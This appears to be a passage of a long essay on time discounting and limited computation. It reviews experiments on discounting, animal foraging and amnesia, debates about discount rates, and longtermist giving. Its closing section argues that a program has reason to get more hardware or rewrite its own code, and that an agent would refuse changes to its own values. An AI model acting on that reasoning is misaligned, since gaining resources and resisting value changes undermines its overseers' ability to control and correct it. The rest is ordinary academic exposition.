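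Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation by showing players how many rounds remain. If the players then behaved differently, that would suggest that remembering the round number had taken effort, since showing the count would not remove a pure time preference.

The model doesn't count the thinking needed to find the best program, so it assumes that players already know which one is best, perhaps from long experience. A player without that experience would have to think about the last round to learn that doing so wasn't worthwhile. Horvitz faced the same problem with programs that reason about how long to reason. He concluded that designers would have to limit such reasoning by trial or by rule of thumb, because it could otherwise go on forever.

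## People pricing payments with and without a delay

People who choose between money now and money later usually look like hyperbolic discounters. They demand a high annual rate of return for waiting a month and a much lower one for waiting several years. Economists have mostly attributed this to people's preferences, such as a special attachment to immediate rewards. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) tests another explanation, that people find it hard to price a delayed payment and make mistakes when they try. The patient forecaster's choices also looked hyperbolic, but only because it couldn't picture distant events clearly. Enke, Graeber and Oprea asked whether the pattern appears even when there is no distant event to picture.

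### Shrinking a payment instead of delaying it

Enke and colleagues gave people lists of choices between two payments. One, such as $50 in 12 months, stayed the same in every row. The other was usually a payment today, which got $2 smaller with each row. The row where someone switched between the two showed roughly how much money today they considered equal to the delayed payment. Delays ranged from about a week to seven years.

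From this price the researchers calculated annual impatience, the share of its value that a payment loses with each year of delay:

annual impatience = 1 − (price/payment)^(12/delay in months)

Someone who values a payment of $50 in one month at $48 today discounts it by 4 percent for the month, which compounds to 39 percent over a year. An exponential discounter discounts at the same annual rate whatever the delay.

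In the other version of the task, participants priced an immediate payment, such as what remained of $50 after it was "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 percent each time. The right answer is $50 × 0.96^12 = $30.64. Enke and colleagues call this an atemporal mirror of the delayed payment. It takes the same repeated multiplication as exponential discounting, but time preference gives no reason to change the answer, because all the money arrives at the same moment. Any answer other than the exponential one is therefore a mistake that can lose the participant money.

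The researchers recruited 500 people on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and gave each person 18 lists of both kinds, in random order. Everyone received $6 and had a one-in-five chance of a bonus that could depend on a choice about shrinking. The choices about delays were hypothetical, so the researchers could ask about payments seven years away and tell participants to assume that the money would certainly arrive. The main comparison uses only the task each person did first, so that one task couldn't influence the other. 254 people did the delay task first, and 246 did the shrinking task first.

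### Too low after a few steps, too high after many

Annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year when payments were delayed, and by 4.8 points, or 86 percent as much, for every 12 extra steps when payments shrank without a delay. (A regression table in the 2024 working version gives slightly different figures, 5.8 and 5.1.) So most of the hyperbolic pattern appeared even when there was no delay.

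On average, participants priced payments too low after a few steps and too high after many. The table shows how these errors produce a hyperbolic pattern, using an invented participant whose price is always one-fifth of the way from the correct price to $25.

| Times shrunk | Correct price of $50 | Participant's price | Correct annual impatience | Participant's annual impatience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
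| 1 | $48.00 | $43.40 | 39% | 82% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $29.51 | 39% | 41% |
| 36 | $11.50 | $14.20 | 39% | 34% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $6.30 | 39% | 26% |

After one step, this participant looks more than twice as impatient as the correct answer implies. After 84 steps, or seven years, their price is almost four times too high.

This fits poorly with the simple idea that limited computation makes agents care less about the future. Limited reasoning made these people insensitive to the number of steps, which looks like impatience over short delays and excessive patience over long ones. Their answers shifted toward a middling price, not toward zero. Telling them that $50 shrunk 12 times leaves $30.64 would correct the mistake at once, and they would presumably welcome that, since the mistake costs them money.

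But the average prices don't show what people were doing wrong. A group in which four-fifths answer correctly and one-fifth click on a random row would produce the same average prices as the invented participant, because a random row averages about $25. Mistakes near the ends of the list also go mostly in one direction. Almost any mistake is too high when the right price is $1.62, and most are too low when it is $48. People may follow a rule that gives delay too little weight, or they may sometimes answer carelessly, but neither would be a time preference.

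Enke and colleagues also compared each person's answers to matching problems, such as $40 in 6 months and $40 shrunk 6 times. After they removed the variation due to the problems themselves, the correlation was 0.34. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it is about as high as the correlation other researchers found when people answered the same questions about delays twice, several months apart. Some of the correlation may come from how people use the screen. Both versions had the same layout and numbers, so a person who tends to switch near the middle of a list would do so in both.

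Gabaix and Graeber, in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, extend the idea beyond delays. In their model, people make larger errors on more complex problems and respond less to their details. Their experiments support these predictions for several kinds of economic decision.

### Doubt, vouchers and algebra

Another 645 people priced hypothetical delayed payments and then stated how certain they were that the payment was worth what their choices implied. They expressed some doubt about 75 percent of their decisions. They also completed two of the lists twice, and in 60 percent of these repeats they gave a different answer the second time. Among decisions with no sign of doubt or inconsistency, annual impatience declined only about a tenth as fast as the delay grew as it did among the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that mistakes account for at least 90 percent of the decline.

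That figure is probably too precise for this kind of evidence, because the researchers could not control who felt certain. Someone who would take the full delayed payment at any delay has an easy choice, repeats it exactly and shows no decline in impatience, so such people may be overrepresented among the confident and consistent. Enke and colleagues note that choosing the end of a list can make people look artificially consistent. But differences between people don't fully explain the link, because the same person's choices also reacted less to delay on lists where that person felt less certain than usual.

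A further 500 people chose between food-delivery vouchers worth $40 to $50, with a one-in-four chance of getting one of their choices. Each voucher was valid for only seven days, starting on a date up to a year ahead. Unlike choices about hypothetical money, these had real stakes, and people couldn't easily use a voucher for next spring to pay for food today. Doubtful and inconsistent decisions were again more hyperbolic than the others.

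In the last experiment, the researchers made the problem harder by writing the amounts as arithmetic expressions for 153 people, so that $40 became "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", and doing the same to the dates for another 149. Participants had 25 seconds to answer. Their average doubt was 35 percent, compared with 22 percent in the ordinary version. They changed their answers on 67 percent of repeated lists, compared with 60 percent, and their annual impatience fell by 8.8 points per extra year, compared with 6.9.

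This is better evidence that difficulty causes the pattern, because the underlying amounts and delays were like those in the ordinary version. But the wording and the time limit changed together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

### Impatience that mistakes don't explain

Enke and colleagues found one effect that seems to be a real response to time. They took choices between a payment now and a later one, and moved both payments four to six months into the future. This wouldn't change an exponential discounter's annual impatience, but it would make someone with a special attachment to the present more patient. People became more patient, by about 4 percentage points. When the researchers added the same number of shrinking steps to both payments, people's apparent impatience rose by about 4 points. The effect of moving the payments was no stronger when people felt doubtful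 or when the wording was complicated.

So some attachment to the present seems real, but it is much smaller than a common way of measuring it suggests. Economists often fit a curve that discounts everything after the present by an extra factor, on top of exponential discounting. When Enke and colleagues fitted this curve to the shrinking task, the extra factor was 0.85, which an economist would normally read as strong evidence of attachment to the present. That reading would be wrong here, because nothing in the task was delayed. The confused social scientist in Gabaix and Laibson's paper would make the same error.

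The shrinking task also can't show how impatient people are overall, because the researchers chose the 4 percent. It only tests whether people's impatience changes with delay as it would if mistakes were the cause. The fitted curves for delayed money give a rough estimate of overall impatience. In the first experiment, they imply a steady discount of about 20 percent a year, on top of an extra discount for anything not immediate. In the second, the steady discount is about 28 percent a year for decisions that people felt certain about. People therefore still discounted a lot when they felt certain, though at a steadier rate.

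Even a steady discount of 28 percent may not be a pure time preference. Someone with expensive credit-card debt has a good reason to want $40 today, however much they care about next year. Enke and colleagues take no position on whether choices about money measure true time preferences. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, they attributed anomalies in these choices to "complexity rather than time or risk preferences". In the published abstract, they make a narrower claim about the hyperbolic pattern in these choices. They leave open whether mistakes matter as much when people choose between experiences, such as a meal or an hour of rest.

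### An hour to think

If limited reasoning makes people short-sighted, more time to think should make them less so. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022), in *Waiting to Choose*, tested this by paying 122 online workers $20 to count the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, an unpleasant task that took about a minute per table. The workers could spread the job over two one-hour periods, but postponing work usually meant doing more tables in total. On the terms that penalized delay most, a worker could do 40 tables in the first period, 60 in the second, or a mixture. Doing the tables early did not end the session any sooner.

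Some workers chose as soon as they learned the terms. Others had to wait an hour before choosing, and their first work period started right after they chose. Neither group had a time limit for deciding. The workers who waited assigned 17 percent more tables to the first period than those who chose immediately. They put all the work in that period in 73 percent of their choices, compared with 46 percent for the other group.

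Imas and colleagues ran two more versions to find out why. In one, workers also spent an hour without work, but didn't learn the terms until the hour was over. They chose about the same as workers who hadn't waited, so an idle hour alone made no clear difference. In the other, workers learned the terms at the start and made a binding choice right away about the same two later periods. Someone who gives special weight to the present should be at least as patient here as after the wait, because neither period has begun. These workers' choices were only about 40 percent of the way from the immediate choice to the choice after a wait.

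The online workers could have talked to other people or looked things up during the hour. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory, where participants could do neither, the wait still raised early work by 14 percent. The wait didn't improve scores on a short test of reflective thinking that participants hadn't known about. The extra thought seems to have helped only with the choice they had been considering.

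The researchers also handed out coupons at a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A coupon was worth one bag of flour on the first day and one more for each day the customer kept it, up to five. When customers could use the coupon on the day they got it, 25 percent took the single bag. When they had to wait until the next day to use it, 9 percent took the single bag. Imas and colleagues say they can't rule out other explanations in this setting.

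In all these experiments, the patient choice also gave people a better total, either less work or more flour, so the results don't show whether thinking makes people more patient or just more accurate. The two explanations predict different results for long delays. If thinking just makes people more accurate, and they price a payment seven years away too high, as they did after 84 steps of shrinking, an hour of thought should lower their price and make them look less patient. Experiments with waiting periods of only hours or days can't test this.

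### Occupied minds and test scores

Another approach is to reduce people's capacity for thinking. In 2003, Hinson, Jameson and Whitney reported that people discounted delayed money more steeply while holding other information in memory. In 2006, Franco-Watkins and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the extra task had made people's answers more random.

Random choices can look like impatience. Suppose 80 percent of people would choose the later payment if they could concentrate, and distraction makes a quarter of them choose at random. The share choosing the later payment then falls to 72.5 percent. But if only 20 percent would normally choose it, the same distraction raises the share to 27.5 percent, and the group looks more patient. To show that cognitive load makes people favour the present, an experiment therefore needs some questions where most people would normally choose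 the later payment and some where few would.

A similar problem affects research on intelligence. Shamosh and Gray combined 24 studies in 2008 and found that people with higher intelligence scores tended to discount less. The correlation was about −0.23, so intelligence scores account for roughly 5 percent of the differences in discounting between people. Enke and colleagues list studies in which patience about money predicts whether children graduate from high school, how wealthy people are, and how much countries invest in education.

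Better reasoning may reduce discounting, but these correlations have other possible explanations. Patient pupils may study more and score better as a result. Children from rich families may do well in tests and also have less need for money today. People who have learned to trust institutions may be more likely to believe that a later payment will arrive.

Mistakes in pricing could add to the correlation too. Enke and colleagues point out that many studies with real rewards use delays of about a month at most. A person who reacts too little to the length of a delay will look very impatient when delays are this short. The invented participant in the table has an annual impatience of 82 percent on the one-step question, but only 26 percent on the 84-step question. If researchers asked only about payments many years away, people who are bad at this arithmetic might look more patient than those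 who are good at it.

### Monkeys that seem impatient in one task and patient in another

Animals in laboratories often act as if a reward loses half its value in a few seconds. Such impatience would harm an animal that has to find food, and Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, suspected that the standard test was misleading. They gave four rhesus monkeys two tasks in the same sessions.

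In the standard task, a monkey chose between a small drink soon and a larger one later. The colour of a bar on a screen showed the size of the drink and its height showed the delay, up to six seconds. Shorter delays were followed by longer waits before the next trial, so every trial took the same time. A monkey would therefore have drunk the most by always choosing the larger drink. Instead, the monkeys' choices implied that a drink lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

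The other task resembled feeding from a bush that gradually runs out of berries. A monkey could stay and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was smaller than the last. It could also leave and wait 4.8 to 12.8 seconds for the drinks to become large again. An impatient animal would stay too long. All four monkeys left much earlier than their choices in the standard task predicted, and close to the time that would give them the most to drink overall. Once Blanchard and Hayden excluded some unusually early departures, three of the four stayed slightly too long. The monkeys were no more reluctant to leave on days when they looked more impatient in the standard task.

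Blanchard and Hayden think that monkeys don't understand the extra wait after the drink in the standard task. Suppose a monkey can have 97 microlitres after one second or 135 after four. Each trial lasts seven seconds whichever drink it picks, including a one-second pause, so the larger drink gives 19 microlitres per second and the smaller one 14. A monkey that overlooks the extra wait would think the smaller drink gives 97 microlitres every two seconds, or 49 per second, and the larger one 135 every five seconds, or 27 per second. Even a perfectly patient monkey would then pick the smaller drink. This account fits earlier experiments, in which animals discounted less when a signal made the extra wait easier to notice.

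Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, reached a different conclusion about rats. Their rats stayed too long at a depleting source of sugar water, as an impatient animal would. In one experiment, the researchers moved three seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it, leaving the total time unchanged. The rats then left about two rewards earlier, so the timing of the reward within the cycle mattered to them. A separate group left earlier when the wait after each reward was longer, which shows that they had not overlooked that wait.

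Kane and colleagues could describe the rats' behaviour in both tasks with a single curve that discounts immediate and later rewards separately. For some rats, a curve fitted only to foraging predicted choices in the standard task as well as one fitted to those choices. Kane and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons used simpler curves, which may be why they found no common pattern. The monkeys' patience in foraging is still good evidence against treating the standard task as a direct measure of impatience, but the rats' behaviour suggests that some impatience remains even with a better understanding of the task.

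### Discounting money without picturing the future

In the forecaster's model, patience depends on being able to imagine later events, which some people with brain damage can barely do. The best-known of them is K.C., whose motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022) reports that he couldn't recall a single event from his past and experienced "blankness" when he tried to imagine what he might do in the future. His general knowledge was intact.

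*Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) found that K.C. nevertheless discounted future rewards in an orderly way and no more steeply than some people without brain damage. K.C. was only one patient, and healthy people differ a lot in how much they discount. But *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, also by Kwan, Craver and colleagues, reports that later work found no unusually steep discounting in other people with amnesia either. Ordinary patience about money therefore doesn't seem to require detailed foresight.

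Money may be an easy case because its value is mostly general knowledge. A person can know that $100 buys more than $50 without imagining a particular purchase, so K.C. could know the value of the reward without running a simulation. He would find it harder to judge next month's holiday this way. The finding is therefore still compatible with the forecaster's model in cases where the value of an outcome depends on what it will be like.

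Healthy young adults discount the future less when researchers prompt them to picture a future event while they choose. Studies of people with amnesia have had mixed results. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* mentions a study in which the prompts reduced discounting in healthy people but not in patients with hippocampal amnesia. Kwan and colleagues, however, found that the prompts reduced discounting in most of their amnesic patients too.

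Other kinds of damage seem to affect both abilities together. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* (Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues, 2021) reports that damage to this area at the front of the brain leads people to discount steeply and to picture the future less well. The review *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that, among people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, those who have more trouble imagining the future tend to discount more steeply. But the prefrontal area also helps people judge what rewards are worth, and dementia can weaken reasoning and arithmetic as well as imagination. Any of these losses could explain the patients' steeper discounting. K.C., by contrast, had lost the ability to picture the future but kept his general intelligence.

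## A donor who cannot foresee the effects of a gift in a thousand years

Unlike the people in the last section, who knew the size and date of each payment, a donor rarely knows how large a gift's remote effects will be or when they will occur. Suppose a donor has $1 million to give away and no pure time preference, so that a year of healthy life matters as much in the year 3000 as today. Nobody can trace a gift's effects for a thousand years, and a donor who knows this may spend the whole sum on people alive now, as someone who cared little about later generations would.

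### Less probable, not less important

Governments often discount future costs and benefits at a fixed annual rate. One common defence is that remote effects are less likely to happen. The philosopher Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, agreed that predictions about the further future are often less likely to be correct, but denied that this is a reason to give correct predictions less weight. He repeated the argument in an appendix to his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* and in a 1992 paper with the economist Tyler Cowen.

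His example is radiation escaping from storage. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, he writes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The usual formula gives about 285 million.) Someone who expects medicine to find a remedy by then, and so thinks the later deaths a billion times less likely, has a good reason to worry less about them. But if those deaths did happen, each would matter as much as a death next year.

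Parfit would rather discount each prediction by how likely it is to be false. People who discount by time instead end up claiming that remote harms are unimportant when they only think them unlikely. Discounting by time can also lead to wrong decisions, since probabilities don't fall by a fixed percentage per year, and some rise. If a steel drum of waste has a 1 percent chance of starting to leak each year, the chance that it has leaked is 10 percent after 10 years and 98 percent after 400.

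High discount rates can still work fairly well in practice. Quiggin (2007), in *Discounting the future, yet again*, points out that project promoters tend to overstate benefits, mostly by ignoring what might go wrong, and that a high rate offsets this. He calls this being "right for the wrong reasons". Suppose the correct rate is 4 percent and the promoters forecast twice the true benefits. If the benefits continue every year forever, using 8 percent instead halves their present value and exactly cancels the error. If there is a single benefit in 100 years, the higher rate divides its present value by 44, although dividing by 2 would be enough to correct the error.

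*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a small discount rate against Parfit, arguing that a decision-maker should allow for outcomes that don't depend on the details of any particular model, such as human extinction. Such a rate works best for events that would end the effects of every option alike. A single rate then gives the right answer, and the decision-maker doesn't have to estimate the same risk again for each option.

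### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, made a case like Parfit's in "Against Discount Rates", a January 2008 blog post. He accepted discounting for inflation, for other profitable uses of the money, and for catastrophes that might destroy the beneficiaries. He rejected the idea that clean water for a poor family in 2008 is 5 percent more important in itself than clean water for a similar family in 2009, and compared that view to racial discrimination. At 5 percent a year, sparing one person from torture today would justify torturing 168 people a century later, and it would have been worth burning about 1.2 billion people in 2008 to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600.

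The economist Robin Hanson replied that people care little about those who live at other times. The living can't give the dead better experiences, but they could remember and revere them, as many of the dead wanted, and they mostly don't. He concluded that generations have conflicting interests and should try to make deals, in which the present invests for the future and the future honours the present in return. But his claim that people care little describes how they behave, while Yudkowsky's claim was about what they should value. People may also neglect the dead because they doubt that honouring them does any good.

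Hanson also defended discounting in a longer post, which one commenter took to mean that someone who knows little about future people's needs may do better to pass resources on and let them decide. At 5 percent interest, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century, so a gift made today has to do a lot of good to beat a later one. That affects when the donor should give but not how much later people matter. Parfit had already answered a related argument by pointing out that later harms are no less bad for being cheaper to compensate. If a policy will cause genetic deformities in twenty years, a small sum invested now could compensate the victims, and the sum needed is smaller for later deformities. But the lower cost is irrelevant if nobody is going to pay the compensation.

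In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen defends pure time preference. He suggests that moral philosophers have agreed too easily on a rate of zero because they overlook reasons that depend on who is choosing, such as a parent's reasons to favour their own children. Parfit had objected that this kind of favouritism should level off after some generations and should not extend to grave harms, but Mogensen finds neither objection convincing. If he is right, some donors may discount the future without appealing to uncertainty. The donor in this section, however, has already decided to count generations equally.

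### When something can wipe out the effect

An agent with a constant chance of dying weighs later outcomes just as an exponential discounter does. So does a donor if there is the same small chance r each year that something permanently wipes out the effect of the gift. The chance that the effect lasts t years is (1 − r)^t, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rt). The expected value of the gift in year t is therefore

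e^(−rt) × (value in year t if the effect has lasted)

At r = 0.1 percent a year, 37 percent remains after 1,000 years. The table gives the percentage for other rates. The last column is for a donor who thinks rates of 1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally likely.

| Years | r = 1% | r = 0.1% | r = 0.01% | r unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 90 | 99 | 68 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01 | 37 | 90 | 45 |
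| 10,000 | 0 | less than 0.01 | 37 | 18 |

When the donor does not know the rate, the decline slows with time, as it did when a chess program's chance of searching further varied between positions. An effect that has lasted 1,000 years almost certainly had the lower rate, so that rate determines nearly all the weight on the remote future.

The commenter who argued with Tim Tyler about chess programs asked whether a discount would also suit a go player whose skill changes unpredictably. About twice a year the player has a small stroke that turns 5 percent of his wins into losses, and about once a year he has an insight that turns 10 percent of his losses into wins. The commenter guessed that a discount would not fit, but hadn't done the maths. If the strokes and insights come at random, the player's expected chance of winning drifts toward one half, and any lead over one half shrinks as e^(−0.2t),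 with t in years. A player who wins 70 percent of his games today can expect to win about 57 percent in five years. If a win scores one point and a loss minus one, his expected score per game falls from 0.40 to 0.15. The benefit of his present skill therefore fades exponentially, although he cares about a game in five years as much as one today.

### Two ways to give away a million dollars

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a rate like r to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing human extinction would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by p = 2 × 10^−14. He gets this figure by assuming that humanity could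 raise the chance by one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for a thousand years, and that $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour.

Even if the gift makes the difference, something may later make it irrelevant. Humanity may die out anyway, or another intelligent species may evolve to fill the gap that extinction would have left. Tarsney's r is the rate of all such events. If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, as he assumes, that is 600,000 times the benefit of the health programme each year. Adding up the discounted benefits gives approximately

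p × 600,000/r = 0.000000012/r

The extinction gift is better only if this is greater than 1, so r must be below 0.000000012 a year, or one such event in 83 million years.

The result changes if humanity spreads to other stars, because the settled region then expands like a sphere and the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. The sum of t³e^(−rt) over all future times is 6/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower can make the gift ten thousand times as valuable. The extinction gift now does more good than the health programme if r is below 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years. It does only about 0.03 percent as much good when r is 0.1 percent a year, but about 33,000 times as much when r is 0.001 percent a year.

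Tarsney chose most of his figures to make the far future look unpromising. If $1 million instead lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and a future civilization on Earth produces a hundred times as much value as today's, the threshold without space settlement rises to 0.006 a year, half a million times higher. His assumption that r stays constant is also meant to be cautious, because many people expect the risk of extinction to fall if humanity gets through the present period, though the philosopher David Thorstad has argued against this.

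Allowing for uncertainty about r favours the extinction gift even more. If there is one chance in a thousand that humanity settles the stars, and then one in a thousand that r is a millionth or less, the expected value of the gift is at least 47 times that of the health programme. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the challenge if donors simply maximise expected value, but that the case for it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people are reluctant to act on. One reviewer of his paper thought some of the most favourable scenarios might have a probability as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney calls that overconfident, but admits that such judgements are partly subjective.

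### Two gifts with the same date

A discount function gives the same weight to everything that happens at the same time, but the donor's weights also depend on the gift. If each year a legal reform has a 1 percent chance of being undone and a seed bank has a 0.01 percent chance of being destroyed, the donor gives almost no weight to the reform's effects in year 1,000 and about 90 percent weight to the seed bank's. Tarsney's example is a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which will probably still be there in a million years, though it will benefit nobody. He suspects that preventing extinction is a better way to help the far future than changing institutions or values, because later events can more easily undo such changes or bring them about anyway.

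Uncertainty about the size of an effect doesn't necessarily reduce its weight. If a gift has equal chances of providing nothing or 200 years of healthy life, its expected value is 100 years, the same as a gift certain to provide 100. A cautious donor might prefer the certain gift, but would prefer it just as much if both gifts took effect next week. A donor who distrusts a remote estimate may adjust it up or down, as the patient forecaster did.

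### Not knowing whether the effect is good or bad

So far the donor has known what the gift does while its effect lasts. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people are ignorant of most of the consequences of their actions, and therefore can't use consequences to decide what to do. Greaves (2016) agrees in *Cluelessness* that even trivial acts have large effects that nobody can foresee. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This probably changes which children some of them conceive, and so everything those children and their descendants do.

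The number of people affected by a gift grows with each generation, so its effects don't die away as some philosophers have hoped. They won't fully cancel out either. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, their total will on average be about 80 units away from zero, which is far more than the value of helping one person across a road.

Greaves nevertheless thinks that these effects shouldn't trouble anyone deciding whether to help. Helping might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past, and nobody has a reason to think either is more likely to do so. The possible dictator therefore lowers the expected value of both options equally and doesn't affect the choice. A discount weight of zero would have the same result, but here he would count in full if there were any evidence that helping made him more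 likely.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The general principle leads to contradictions. The chance that an unseen book is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if each colour is a separate possibility. Greaves answers that this only shows that the principle must be restricted, and that medical statistics depends on such reasoning. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* makes a weaker claim, that baseless speculation about remote effects is no compelling reason to revise the expected value of saving a life. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves can't separate these easy cases from the harder ones in the way she does.

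In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) rejects Lenman's conclusion for statistical reasons. As an illustration, suppose each gift does one unit of foreseeable good, and its unforeseeable effects average zero with a standard deviation of 100 units. A single gift then has only a 50.4 percent chance of doing good overall. If the unforeseeable effects are independent, 10,000 such gifts together have an 84 percent chance, and a million are almost certain to do good overall.

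This calculation works only if the unforeseeable effects average zero, and sometimes there are reasons to think that they don't. Greaves gives the example of paying for bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for generations, because those children go on to have children and because other parents change how many children they choose to have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The total effect could be larger than the benefit to the children saved, and nobody knows how to weigh the arguments, a situation Greaves calls complex cluelessness.

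Greaves explores the idea that the donor should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the nets do one unit of direct good, and the population effect has an expected value somewhere between −3 and 3. The gift is then worth between −2 and 4 units compared with not giving. Under a liberal rule, an option is wrong only if some other option is better across the whole range, so the donor may give or not give. Under a strict rule, an option is wrong if another is better anywhere in the range, so both choices are wrong. Greaves also takes seriously the reply that the donor should settle on one probability and maximise expected value.

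A donor who heavily discounted the future would have no such trouble. The population effects would count for little, so the donor would choose the nets for their direct benefit. The clueless donor gives the remote effects full weight and so may be unable to choose. Greaves thinks this is why some people who are drawn to giving hold back or give less than they otherwise would. A donor's hesitation over such a gift is therefore some evidence that the donor does not heavily discount the future.

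### Effects left out of the calculation

A donor may also not think of an effect at all. When Greaves wrote, the standard estimate of what bednets achieve counted only the deaths they prevent among children under five. A donor who relied on that figure gave the population effects no weight, without having judged that they were small or would cancel out. The political scientist Emily Clough suggested in 2015 that when foreign donors pay for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may demand less of them. A donor who had never heard of this possibility would leave it out of the decision, as a chess program leaves out moves beyond its search depth.

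The remedy depends on the kind of ignorance. A donor who has overlooked an effect may only need a reminder, although the reminder can leave the donor clueless about a decision that had been easy. A donor who knows about the effect but not whether it is good or bad needs evidence or better analysis. A donor who knows that an effect is good but may not last can look for a gift that is harder to undo. People can also be unaware of options, as Thorstad has pointed out, so the best gift for the far future may be one that the donor never thinks of.

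### What more computation could settle

Most evidence on long-range forecasts covers at most a few decades. Tarsney cites research on social, economic and technological forecasts, which consistently finds that accuracy falls as the time horizon grows. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies, experts' predictions were only somewhat better than chance about five years out. Tarsney knows of no comparable data for forecasts over more than a century.

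Lower accuracy reduces the expected benefit of planning far ahead. Suppose one of two programmes will do 100 units more good than the other. A donor who picks the better one 60 percent of the time gains 10 units on average over choosing at random, while one who picks it 51 percent of the time gains only 1. But if the difference between the programmes at the later date is 1,000 units, 51 percent accuracy also gains 10 units. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to determine how far ahead the donor should plan.

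More computation would improve some of these forecasts but not others. Suppose ten constitutions look equally durable, but one has a 0.01 percent chance of collapsing each year and the other nine have a 1 percent chance. A donor who supports one at random can expect 9 percent of the gift's benefit to remain after 1,000 years. If a long analysis of the texts would identify the durable one, a donor with enough computation would raise this to 90 percent. The analysis will not help if durability depends on which leaders happen to come to power.

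Tyler and his opponent came to much the same distinction, between uncertainty that more computation can reduce and uncertainty that it can't. Tyler was thinking of games such as chess, where all the information is on the board and the future is uncertain only for lack of computation, while his opponent was thinking of problems with chance built in. Tyler agreed that the world contains both, and gave chaos driven by quantum events as an example of the second kind. His opponent noted that standard decision theory assumes a logically omniscient agent, one that already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent has only the kind of uncertainty that computation can't remove.

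Forecasting a chaotic system requires better measurements as well as more computation. If small errors double every week, predicting one week further ahead requires halving the error in measurements of the present. Predicting a year further ahead requires dividing that error by about 4.5 quadrillion. If human societies behave like this, as Tarsney thinks possible, even an enormous computer would help a donor see only a little further ahead.

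Tarsney's r can be high either because a gift's effects don't last or because the donor can't tell which will last, since his probabilities reflect both the donor's evidence and the donor's limited ability to draw conclusions from it. He thinks the donor's ignorance is the more serious obstacle. Someone who knew the objective chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for putting humanity on a better course, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade the people who mattered. But this person would have perfect information as well as unlimited computation, so the example doesn't show how much computation alone would achieve.

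Tyler suggested a way to tell whether someone discounts the future because of risk. If a person adopts a safer way of life and starts to give later events more weight, the discounting was a response to the risk of dying. If the weights stay the same, the discounting was probably part of what the person wants. The reply was that a rational agent might discount for both reasons, and would also adjust its weights when the risk changed. Tyler therefore proposed comparing the agent's weights with those that the risks alone would produce, and treating any remaining discount as preference. In the donor's case, an observer could reduce r for one gift, for instance by building a stronger vault for the seed bank. At r = 0.01 percent, a donor who counts all generations equally should give the seed bank's effects in year 1,000 a weight of 90 percent. A donor who also had a pure time preference of 0.1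 percent a year would give them about 33 percent.

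## An agent that can enlarge its own resources

A stronger vault lowers the risk to the seed bank without changing the donor. Some agents can also change themselves. A person can study, a firm can hire analysts, and a program may be able to get faster hardware or rewrite its own code. Such an agent has reason to remove the limits on its computation while keeping its preferences.

### Two agents that both take the 10

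Suppose two agents must each choose between 10 units now and 15 units ten steps later. One is a discounter, which foresees everything but has a pure time preference with γ = 0.95, so it values the 15 units at 15 × 0.95^10, or about 9. The other is short-sighted. It does not discount, but it sees only five steps ahead and assigns no value to anything later, so it values the 15 units at zero. Both agents therefore take the 10 units now. The table shows what each would choose if the situation changed.

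| Change | Discounter | Short-sighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 now | 10 now |
| The agent can see ten steps ahead | 10 now | 15 later |
| Someone reliably tells the agent about the 15 | 10 now | 15 later |
| The later reward rises to 17 | 17 later | 10 now |
| The 15 comes after five steps | 15 later | 15 later |

More foresight or better information changes the short-sighted agent's choice but not the discounter's. A slightly larger reward changes the discounter's choice, because it values 17 units in ten steps at 10.2, while the short-sighted agent would ignore even a million units that far ahead.

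The agents also differ in which changes to themselves they would accept. The discounter would refuse to raise its γ to 1, because its new version would wait for the 15, which the present version values at 9. The short-sighted agent would gain 5 units by seeing ten steps ahead, so by its own values it should be willing to give up anything less than that for the upgrade. It can't see this gain in advance, but it might infer from experience that longer foresight tends to increase its reward. If it has missed an extra 5 units in one choice out of four, longer foresight is worth 1.25 units per choice on average.

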